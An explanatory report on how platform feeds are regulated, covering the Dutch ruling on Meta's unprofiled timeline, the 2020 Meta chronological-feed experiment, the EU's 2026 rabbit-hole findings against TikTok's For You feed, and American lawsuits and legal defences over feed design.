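Bits of Freedom (2026) reported in February that most Dutch users could choose between Meta's profiled timeline and a chronological timeline of posts from accounts they follow. About 4 per cent were still waiting, and Meta told the appeal court that they would get the changes by mid-March. In May Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly. The case was pending when Fabbri wrote about it at the end of July.

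The order covers only the Netherlands. Meta says such questions belong to the European Commission and other regulators, not to national courts. Fabbri disagrees because the DSA also allows private parties to sue, and notes that the Commission has not yet published an official interpretation of the rule on switches.

### What platforms disclose and how many people switch

Requiring platforms to explain their rankings has achieved less than requiring them to let users switch feeds. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) cites several scholars who doubted from the start that a few vague sentences in the terms and conditions would educate anyone. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024, and found that auditors used inconsistent methods. One reason is that nobody has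 defined "plain and intelligible language" or the "most significant" criteria, so platforms and auditors set their own standards.

A clear explanation can also be false. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only the explanations would have found them clear, without learning that they were false.

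The auditors mostly use techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and checking that a control works at one moment. Such a check could confirm that Instagram had a chronological feed but miss that the setting disappeared when the user reopened the app. Solarova and colleagues recommend tests with simulated users, which could easily catch this problem. A script would select the unprofiled feed, close the app, reopen it and record which feed appeared.

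Little public evidence exists on how many people switch to a feed without profiling. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often users change their recommender settings, including how often they choose such a feed, so the DSA's main enforcer apparently did not have good figures either. The companies at the Partnership on AI's workshop put the share of users who adjust any control at one or two per cent. But in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, which offers its two feeds side by side, 24 per cent of participants were already using the chronological one. They were active users who had agreed to join a study, so the share among all users is probably lower. Still, the contrast suggests that low use of a hidden setting is poor evidence that people don't want it.

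### Three months in chronological order

The largest published test of a chronological feed comes from the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess of Princeton University, with other academics and researchers at Meta, published the results in *Science* in 2023. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

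Meta recruited adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The researchers gave a randomly chosen group on each service a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while the others kept the usual ranking.

Participants with the chronological feed spent about 21 per cent less time a day on the services than those with the usual ranking. This figure is calculated from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), which reports that the chronological group spent 37 per cent more time a day than the average American user, and the group with the usual ranking 73 per cent more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79).

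The content they saw also changed. The table shows each kind of content's approximate share of the feed, calculated from the averages and percentage changes the center reports.

| Content | Facebook, usual ranking | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, usual ranking | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
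| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Posts in Facebook's chronological feed were more civil but less reliable. More of them came from politically moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. The chronological feed might suit someone who mainly wants to avoid abuse, but people who rely on Facebook for news might be better off with the usual ranking.

The experiment found no significant effect on hostility between the parties, disagreement over issues or political knowledge. A post on the blog tecunningham (2023) calculates that the experiment could have missed an effect on hostility of up to about 0.03 standard deviations. The post estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures, because the experiment changed each participant's feed for about six weeks before the survey and left their friends' feeds alone. Social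 media could then account for up to 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of the 1.1 rise in hostility between the parties in America over 40 years. The multiplier is a rough guess, and the post concludes that social media is probably not the main cause of the rise, partly because hostility began rising about 20 years before social media existed.

The fall in time spent is harder to interpret as a gain or a loss. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people might leave sooner because the feed interests them less or because it is easier to stop using. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election scored 0.060 standard deviations higher on an index of happiness, which gives some support to the second explanation. But this effect is small, and giving up a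 service differs from using it with another ranking.

People spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Iyer reports that those with the chronological feed spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok (about 2.2 extra hours over the whole study) and 20 per cent more on YouTube (about 5.6 extra hours). A person who turns off profiling in one app may therefore spend more time being profiled in another.

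### When the comparison feed changed

The finding about untrustworthy sources is open to dispute because Meta was changing its usual ranking during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent after election day. The usual ranking may therefore have looked better during the experiment than it normally would. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, reports that a letter in *Science* set out the criticism in September 2024.

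Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different if they had given the treatment group a different alternative to Facebook's ranking. Bagchi and colleagues object that the control group's feed changed midway through the study and that the paper did not report the change.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent fall, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 2.6 ÷ 0.76 = 3.4 per cent of the usual feed. The chronological feed, at 4.4 per cent, would then have contained about 28 per cent more of this material than the usual feed, instead of 69 per cent more.

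The true correction could be smaller, because the fall began only after election day, nearly six weeks into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues note that it could also be larger, if a surge of election falsehoods hid part of the measures' effect. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, too. The emergency measures probably exaggerated the advantage of Facebook's ranking, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

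Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knows researchers are studying it. They do not show that Meta did this, and the election was reason enough for emergency measures. But Meta did not have to record its changes, even though the researchers had to register their plans in advance, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

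### How much the choice is worth

The case for a right to refuse profiling does not depend on the chronological feed being better on average. Someone trying to stop gambling may want a feed that ignores what they watched last month. A voter may want to see every post from the local paper before an election, including posts a model predicts she will skip. The Amsterdam court likewise treated the choice of a feed as part of the freedom to gather information. People who prefer the usual ranking can keep it.

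Critics can answer that the option changes very little because few people choose it. The profiled feed remains the default, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that platforms may still nudge users towards one option, provided they do not materially impair a free and informed decision. Platforms also design the alternative. If people with a chronological feed spend a fifth less time on Facebook, Meta has a financial reason to keep that feed unattractive, and Article 38 sets no quality standard for it.

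The right is therefore worth most to people who already know what they want to avoid. It does little for someone who wants a more reliable or less hostile feed but can choose only between a profiled feed and a chronological one. The 2020 results suggest that Meta could reduce the chronological feed's main disadvantage by demoting unreliable sources, which it could do without using data about the reader. It could also keep the same functions in both feeds, so that nobody had to give up part of the app to avoid profiling.

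Since January 2026, Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands have had a visible and lasting switch to an unprofiled feed, while users in Belgium have not, so the two countries can now be compared. Meta could publish how many people in each country use the unprofiled feed, how many return to the profiled one after a month, and how their time in the app changes. If few Dutch users switch even now, it will be harder to attribute low use of the unprofiled feed to hidden menus.

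## TikTok's For You feed under the EU's Digital Services Act

A user who switches to an unprofiled feed avoids the platform's usual ranking but doesn't improve it for anyone else. The DSA therefore also requires very large platforms to look for and reduce harm that their ordinary feeds may cause. The European Commission designated TikTok a very large platform on 25 April 2023, according to *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). It has 178 million EU users, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

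In November 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of neglecting this duty in how its For You feed responds to what people watch. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

### How the feed learns from watching

TikTok fills the screen with one video at a time, so it can record whether the user swipes away from each one at once, watches it to the end or plays it again. In *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2020), the company said the feed also uses likes, comments, follows, captions, sounds, and settings such as language and country. It gave finishing a longer video as an example of a strong sign of interest, and being in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one.

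Smith (2021), in the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, published a simplified ranking formula from an internal document:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Like X's formula, this one multiplies predictions by weights, here called V, and adds the results. E(playtime) is the expected viewing time. According to the document, the company's ultimate goal was to add daily active users, which it pursued by optimising for retention and time spent.

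The table applies the formula to two videos that TikTok might show Dana. The weights and predictions are invented.

| Prediction | Weight | Cycling clip | Sad video about a breakup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20 | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of a comment | 40 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected viewing time | 0.2 per second | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Chance that she plays it | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| **Score** | | **4.9** | **6.5** |
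| **Score without viewing time** | | **2.9** | **1.5** |

Dana is four times as likely to like the cycling clip, but the breakup video ranks first because she will probably watch it for longer. If she does, the system will raise its estimate of how long she will watch similar videos, and they will rank higher next time. If she swipes away after two seconds, they will rank lower. She may send these signals without meaning to, and they don't show whether the video kept playing because she was interested, was worried about a friend or had put the phone down.

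The importance of each signal has changed over time. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) found in bot experiments that following an account influenced the feed most, ahead of liking videos and watching them for longer. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching mattered most. The 2021 formula is therefore a guide to how the system works, but it doesn't describe today's ranking.

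### What counts as a rabbit hole

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes a rabbit hole as a process that draws users into an increasingly narrow, and sometimes more extreme, stream of content. An audit needs a more exact definition. A feed becomes a rabbit hole when one theme takes up a growing share of it because the system keeps responding to how the user reacts to its earlier recommendations. The videos don't have to become more extreme, since the Commission's case is about the repetition of ordinary ones.

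A feed can also narrow because the user wants it to, or because people are uploading more videos on a theme. Suppose the share of sad videos in Dana's feed rises from 5 to 40 per cent in a week. A famous singer has died, so people are uploading more sad videos, and the share rises from 5 to 10 per cent even for an account with no history. Dana has also just split up with her partner, and when asked at the end of the week, she says she would have liked about 15 per cent. The 25 percentage points above that come from the system's inference that somebody who watches sad videos to the end wants more of them.

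These causes are harder to separate in a real feed, because a week of sad videos may change what Dana says she wants, and creators make more of whatever the feed promotes. But an auditor who measured only the rise to 40 per cent would attribute the effect of the singer's death to the algorithm, and a platform that cut the share back to 5 per cent would take away videos that Dana found consoling.

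The DSA's duty covers harm to physical and mental well-being, so a platform may have to act even if Dana wanted the videos.

### What test accounts found

Journalists, campaigners and academics have used test accounts to see how quickly the feed narrows. The Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated accounts for *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021) and had them show their interests only by lingering on or rewatching videos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, created accounts for fictional teenagers in four countries and gave some of them usernames that referred to weight loss, according to The Independent's *TikTok's 'thermonuclear' algorithm showed self-harm and eating disorder content to vulnerable users*. Amnesty International researchers posed as French teenagers for *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification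 on TikTok* (2025) used bots with lighter interests.

| Test | Accounts | What they watched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | One of more than 100 | Sad videos | After 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of recommendations were about sadness or depression |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 8, with a stated age of 13 | Videos on body image and mental health, which they also liked | A video on these subjects every 39 seconds, on average, for half an hour |
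| Amnesty International | 3, with a stated age of 13 | Sad videos | Feeds almost entirely about mental health within 20 minutes, with up to half of the videos sad or depressive |
| *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* | Bots watching about 500 videos a day | Gaming, food or both | Strong growth in the chosen subject, typically within the first 200 videos |

The result for gaming and food suggests that these feeds can fill with sad videos even if TikTok does not favour sadness. The system amplifies whatever holds attention, although the study found that it amplified some interests more than others.

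The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test used few accounts and counted videos about recovering from disordered eating along with videos that encouraged it. A teenager may need the recovery videos, so the center's figure overstates how much harmful material the accounts were shown. Amnesty's test used three accounts, which is enough to show that a harmful feed is possible but not how common it is.

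TikTok told the Wall Street Journal that the newspaper's bots did not represent real users, who have diverse interests. It made a similar objection to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) also argues that automated accounts lack the authenticity and diversity of real ones.

### What real viewing histories add

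That study instead asked people to download their own viewing histories, remove anything they wanted to keep private, and donate the rest. Over time, the 347 participants spent longer on TikTok each day, but their attention to the videos stayed about the same. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this could happen if the feed became harder to leave without becoming more interesting. It could also happen if people had more free time, and the histories do not show which explanation is right.

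*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere et al., 2024) compared donated histories with automated accounts and estimated that TikTok chose between 30 and 50 per cent of the first thousand videos a user saw on the basis of that user's earlier behaviour. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the Wall Street Journal's finding that 93 per cent of the videos its bot received were sad. The Journal's figure is the share of one theme in a narrow feed, while Vombatkere and colleagues counted recommendations that matched any of a person's interests.

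Even if researchers measured the same thing with both methods, they would often get different answers. A bot that lingers on every sad video gives the system the same signal hundreds of times, while most people also watch football, recipes and their friends' videos, which keeps their feeds more varied. *AutoLike* (2025) goes beyond ordinary bots with software that learns which interactions will steer the feed towards a chosen topic. This can uncover the worst a system might do, but it is weak evidence of what the system usually does.

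TikTok's objection is therefore a good reason not to use the bots' results to estimate how many people fall into rabbit holes, but it is a weaker defence against the charge that the feed is dangerous for some users. A depressed teenager who watches sad videos for hours may behave more like the bot than like the average volunteer, and an average across 347 people could easily hide a few such viewers. The most distressed users may also be the least likely to donate their viewing histories.

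Researchers also can't use donated data to determine what the feed would have shown a person if she had skipped the sad videos. They could combine the methods by copying real people's histories to pairs of test accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did with a test account's history, and having only one account in each pair skip such videos. None of these methods measures effects on mental health. To do that, researchers would have to follow real people over time.

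Test accounts are better for checking TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video, because researchers have a complete record of each account's activity. Researchers used them to discover that TikTok gave false "You commented on similar videos" explanations. Even a true explanation may not help much, because telling a user that she watched similar videos would not warn her that the system counted every second of viewing as a reason to show her more.

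### What TikTok's risk assessment covers

Article 34 requires TikTok to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. TikTok must consider whether the design of its recommender system contributes to these risks.

In its 2025 report, TikTok calls the rabbit-hole problem "Concentrated Content". Isola notes that, in the report, TikTok accepts the main premise of the Commission's case, which is that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow a feed and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video follows TikTok's rules. TikTok also acknowledges that recommender systems may contribute to extended use.

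The report then gives a single set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks", which also include social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates their severity as medium-high, their probability as likely, and the overall risk as medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them. A reader cannot tell how much of this risk comes from rabbit holes, or whether it is greater for a 14-year-old than for an adult. Isola also found little information on how often similar videos follow a first viewing or whether they become more extreme. The accounts in the table above were built to measure this, and TikTok could measure it far more accurately with its own records.

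### Whether the safeguards work

Under Article 35, TikTok must reduce the risks it finds with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Its main safeguard against rabbit holes, which it calls dispersion, is to break up runs of similar videos on themes that are acceptable once but may cause problems when seen repeatedly. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists borderline extreme dieting and mental health among these themes. TikTok does not publish how many similar videos it allows in a row.

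The report contains little evidence about dispersion. TikTok supports its lower rating by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules, so, as Isola points out, the number of removals cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out particular keywords or hashtags by March 2025. This is about 1.5 per cent of its 178 million EU users, although the two figures come from different dates. The filtering figure counts people who tried the tool and does not measure whether it changed their feeds.

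Internal documents from American lawsuits suggest that TikTok had better data than it published. According to Chapman and Steinberg, managers would accept at most a 5 per cent fall in viewing time from tools meant to help minors and excessive users limit their use. According to one document, the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok, so the limit would have allowed a cut of about 12 minutes. This limit put engagement ahead of safety, much as Facebook's limit on corrections to its comment metric did. The documents are imperfect evidence because many are undated, they mostly concern American users, and the plaintiffs' lawyers selected them.

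TikTok has also tested a safeguard against repetitive content by switching it off for 10 per cent of its American users, about 15 million people, according to a confidential 2023 document described in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026). One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State, whose account received thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness and suicide. He died by suicide within a month of TikTok assigning his account to this group. The document cannot show whether the safeguard would have prevented his death.

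Regulators should want TikTok to know whether its safeguards work, and withholding one from a random group is a standard way to find out. But the company included children in that group, and according to the document, one purpose was to measure the effect on daily active users. TikTok did not respond to a request for comment on the senators' letter, but had earlier told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". An experiment of this size should have shown how much the safeguard reduced runs of harmful videos. That result, if published, would be better evidence for a risk rating than the number of people who use a keyword filter.

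### Audits and access to data

Article 37 requires a yearly audit, in which the auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and gives an overall opinion. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion (Gjorgjiev, 2026). The services that did better were Stripchat and Snapchat, so TikTok was probably among the 19.

A negative overall audit opinion sounds worse than it is, because one negative conclusion on an individual obligation is enough to produce it. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that only 6 per cent of these conclusions were negative, while 79 per cent were positive. Google (2025) complained about the single-failure rule after its auditor found that it had met 94 per cent of its obligations. The complaint is reasonable, because a missing document and a dangerous feed can produce the same overall result. But a high pass rate is not very reassuring,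 since an auditor can confirm that TikTok has a dispersion system without testing whether a distressed user gets fewer distressing videos.

Article 40 gives regulators access to the data they need to check compliance, and lets them require a platform to explain how it designs and tests its recommender system and how the system works. Approved researchers can also apply for internal data, and others can ask for public data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok was not giving researchers adequate access to public data. Outside researchers have therefore had to rely heavily on bots and volunteers, whose data TikTok can dismiss as unrepresentative.

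The platform must publish its risk assessment, its safeguards and the audit report within about three months of receiving the audit, but may leave out confidential information. The reports for 2025 came out that November. They usually don't include the measurements outsiders would need to check the platform's claims.

### What the Commission alleged in 2026

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can contest before the Commission decides whether it broke the law.

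The findings of 6 February concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had failed to consider important signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night. The documents that Chapman and Steinberg examined indicate that TikTok did track minors' night-time use, at least in the United States, where one study found that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

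The Commission also said that TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

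The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that the DSA neither defines nor explicitly bans addictive design. The Commission's case rests on Articles 34 and 35, so the Commission has to prove that TikTok assessed the risks poorly or did too little about them, not that infinite scroll is illegal. TikTok can therefore argue that other safeguards would be enough.

In July the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had let adults view children's accounts, according to ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026). MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists cyberbullying and predatory behaviour among the risks. The charge concerns the privacy of children's accounts, so TikTok could address it without changing how it ranks videos.

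In its findings of 6 November, the Commission said that TikTok had not properly assessed how its algorithm leads users into rabbit holes and had not taken effective measures against them. Commission officials told reporters that they had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. According to Martin, they deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. The officials said that a chain of hundreds or thousands of such videos could harm people's well-being even if each one looked harmless.

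The officials said that dispersion did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, the button had a strong initial effect, which supports TikTok's claim that users have direct control. But rejected topics sometimes came back once accounts watched them again, which fits the Commission's complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less.

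TikTok said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted the platform's architecture, according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right, because they cannot examine the Commission's file as TikTok can. The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, and did not say in their public statements how many users end up in rabbit holes or how much dispersion reduces repetition.

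### Ranking without viewing time

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. In the example of Dana's feed, removing viewing time would rank the cycling clip (2.9 points) above the breakup video (1.5 points). It would also stop the app from recommending more videos like one that a user kept watching only out of shock or worry.

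The change would not remove every rabbit hole. A user with an eating disorder may like dieting videos, follow the people who make them and ask for more. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the German digital rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, says that people also like or share a video because they want others to notice an issue, not because they want to see more like it. The Commission's description of the problem includes likes as well as viewing time.

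Users who rarely press anything would lose some personalisation. They might get a feed of generally popular videos, or have to answer more questions about their interests. TikTok could instead stop counting viewing time only for videos on themes such as sadness and dieting. That would preserve more of the ordinary feed, but TikTok would have to classify those themes reliably, and it could still lead people into rabbit holes on subjects it had not anticipated. The demand for regular testing is especially useful because the Commission could then compare these options by how many similar videos vulnerable users receive.

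Officials described the findings as a "scene setter" for a proposed EU law on children's use of platforms. The law would forbid ranking children's feeds by engagement alone.

### From a preliminary finding to a fine

TikTok can now reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie estimates the maximum fine at about 10 billion euros, based on the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

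A fine of that size is unlikely. X was fined far less, 120 million euros, and Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that the Commission described TikTok as cooperative and said it wanted to fix the problem, not punish the company. A case can also end without a fine. In December 2025 the Commission closed the advertising part of its investigation after TikTok made binding commitments to publish fuller information about its ads (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). Commitments on the For You feed would be harder to negotiate because viewing time is central to how the feed works.

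By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision on addictive design, minors' accounts or rabbit holes, and the DSA sets no deadline for one. The Commission can order interim measures if it believes users face serious harm in the meantime. It has also been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024, but had not issued preliminary findings on them when it accused TikTok.

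## American lawsuits and state laws over feed design

The European Commission can demand changes to TikTok's feed without proving that the feed made any particular person ill. The United States has no general law of this kind, though members of Congress have proposed several. American plaintiffs instead rely on older law about negligence, deception and public nuisance, and some states have passed laws on feeds for minors.

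### One user's case against Instagram and YouTube

A 20-year-old Californian, identified in court papers as K.G.M. and called Kaley by her lawyers, brought the first of thousands of such claims to end in a jury verdict. She began using YouTube at six and told jurors in Los Angeles that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, so the jury considered only Instagram and YouTube.

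Her lawyers blamed the companies for features that make an app hard to leave, such as autoplay and endless feeds, rather than for particular posts or videos. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these features would mainly raise p, the chance that one item triggers an impulse to see the next.

The jurors also saw internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described their efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. Because wanting young customers is not negligent in itself, Kaley's lawyers also had to persuade the jury that the companies knew, or should have known, that their products were dangerous to young users. YouTube's lawyers argued that no evidence showed the company believed its service was harming young people, and they denied that YouTube was social media.

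The two sides disagreed most about causation. The companies said nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems. But California law required Kaley to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one, so jurors could accept that she had other troubles and still find in her favour.

General research cannot settle a dispute like this. Allcott and colleagues found no significant change in depression or anxiety when adults cut their use for a few weeks, but that result reveals little about a girl who started at six. Although experts can testify about how endless feeds affect young people on average, nobody can observe how her childhood would have gone without Instagram.

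On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It also found that they had failed to warn adequately of the danger and had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", according to the legal news service MLex. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, of which Meta was to pay 70 per cent and YouTube 30 per cent. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, split in roughly the same proportions (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026).

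Meta's share of the verdict is about $4.2 million. Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion, or about $4.2 million every 11 minutes. The verdict matters more as a guide to what the other claims might be worth.

In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*). No second Los Angeles jury had reached a verdict by the end of October. The next two young plaintiffs chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. Jury selection then began for two more, aged 16 and 18. Meta had just settled with one of them, and two days later it settled with the other. That left Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

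### New Mexico's claims of deception and nuisance

A state can sue without showing that an app made a particular person ill. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*). The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

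In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, which the judge compared to air pollution (Fortune, 2026). The ruling came closer to addressing ranking than the Los Angeles verdict did, because it listed content recommendations, along with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, among the features Meta had used to keep teenagers on its apps longer. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, about three-quarters of it for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The court also told Meta to change how its services work, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Meta said it would appeal.

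These sums were not for harmful ranking alone, because the case also concerned the sexual exploitation of children. The $25 billion that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October has even less to do with feeds, because it came from a separate case over what Facebook had told users about privacy and content moderation (Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)).

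Deception law can fail to improve feeds because it penalises a company for making claims that do not match what it knows. The company can comply by making more modest claims without changing how it ranks content.

### Who is responsible for a recommendation

Platforms have two main defences against these lawsuits. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provided. The victim of a libellous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if a user posts the same letter on Facebook, the victim can sue only the user. Congress wrote this rule before personalised feeds existed, and courts disagree about whether it protects a platform that picks a post for a particular person.

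In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook had recommended Hamas's posts to people likely to sympathise. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Facebook, reasoning that publishers have always decided where to put other people's words and whom to show them to, and that using an algorithm to do so makes no difference. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

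In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), by contrast, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a mother to sue over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah Anderson, who had attempted a "blackout challenge" that appeared in her For You feed. The court held that TikTok's recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. It suggested that it might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

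Both positions have an awkward consequence. Under *Force*, a company that shows a dangerous video to a child who never asked for it has the same protection as one that merely stores the video. Under *Anderson*, Section 230 might not protect any feed that involves selecting content, even though selecting content is a large part of what publishers do. The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but it decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

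Kaley's lawyers avoided the problem by suing over design. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes this approach as a shift away from claims about content. The approach does not work in every court. Judge Kuhl allowed negligence claims over design to go ahead in October 2023. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the related federal cases in Oakland, ruled that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, algorithms that promote addictive engagement, and the lack of default limits on when and how long children could use the apps. She allowed others, such as claims over poor parental controls.

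Platforms can also argue that an endless feed of dull videos would not hook anyone, so any harm must come from the content. For autoplay, a good reply is that a company can switch it off for some users, keep the videos the same, and attribute any drop in viewing to the feature. This test is much harder to apply to a ranking formula, because changing the formula also changes which videos people see. Ranking is therefore one of the hardest parts of a feed to challenge in an American court, even though it may influence what a child watches more than autoplay does.

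### Feeds that only follow the user

The second defence is the First Amendment, which protects editorial choices from government interference. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does.

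The majority did not address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm might not express the company's views if it automatically shows each person whatever it predicts that person will like.

Few real feeds fit that description completely. YouTube demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and TikTok says it breaks up runs of videos about dieting. Such decisions strengthen a platform's claim that it exercises editorial judgement. A company that ranked purely by predicted engagement would have a weaker claim, so the feed that critics like least could be the easiest to regulate. Ranking weights are harder to classify. When X counts a reply as worth five reposts, that could be a judgement about what deserves attention or an estimate of what keeps people on X.

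The two defences can pull against each other, as the table shows.

| How a court views the feed | Protection under Section 230 | Protection under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own expression | Weaker, if the court follows *Anderson* | Stronger |
| An automatic response to users' behaviour | Stronger, if the court follows *Force* | Weaker |

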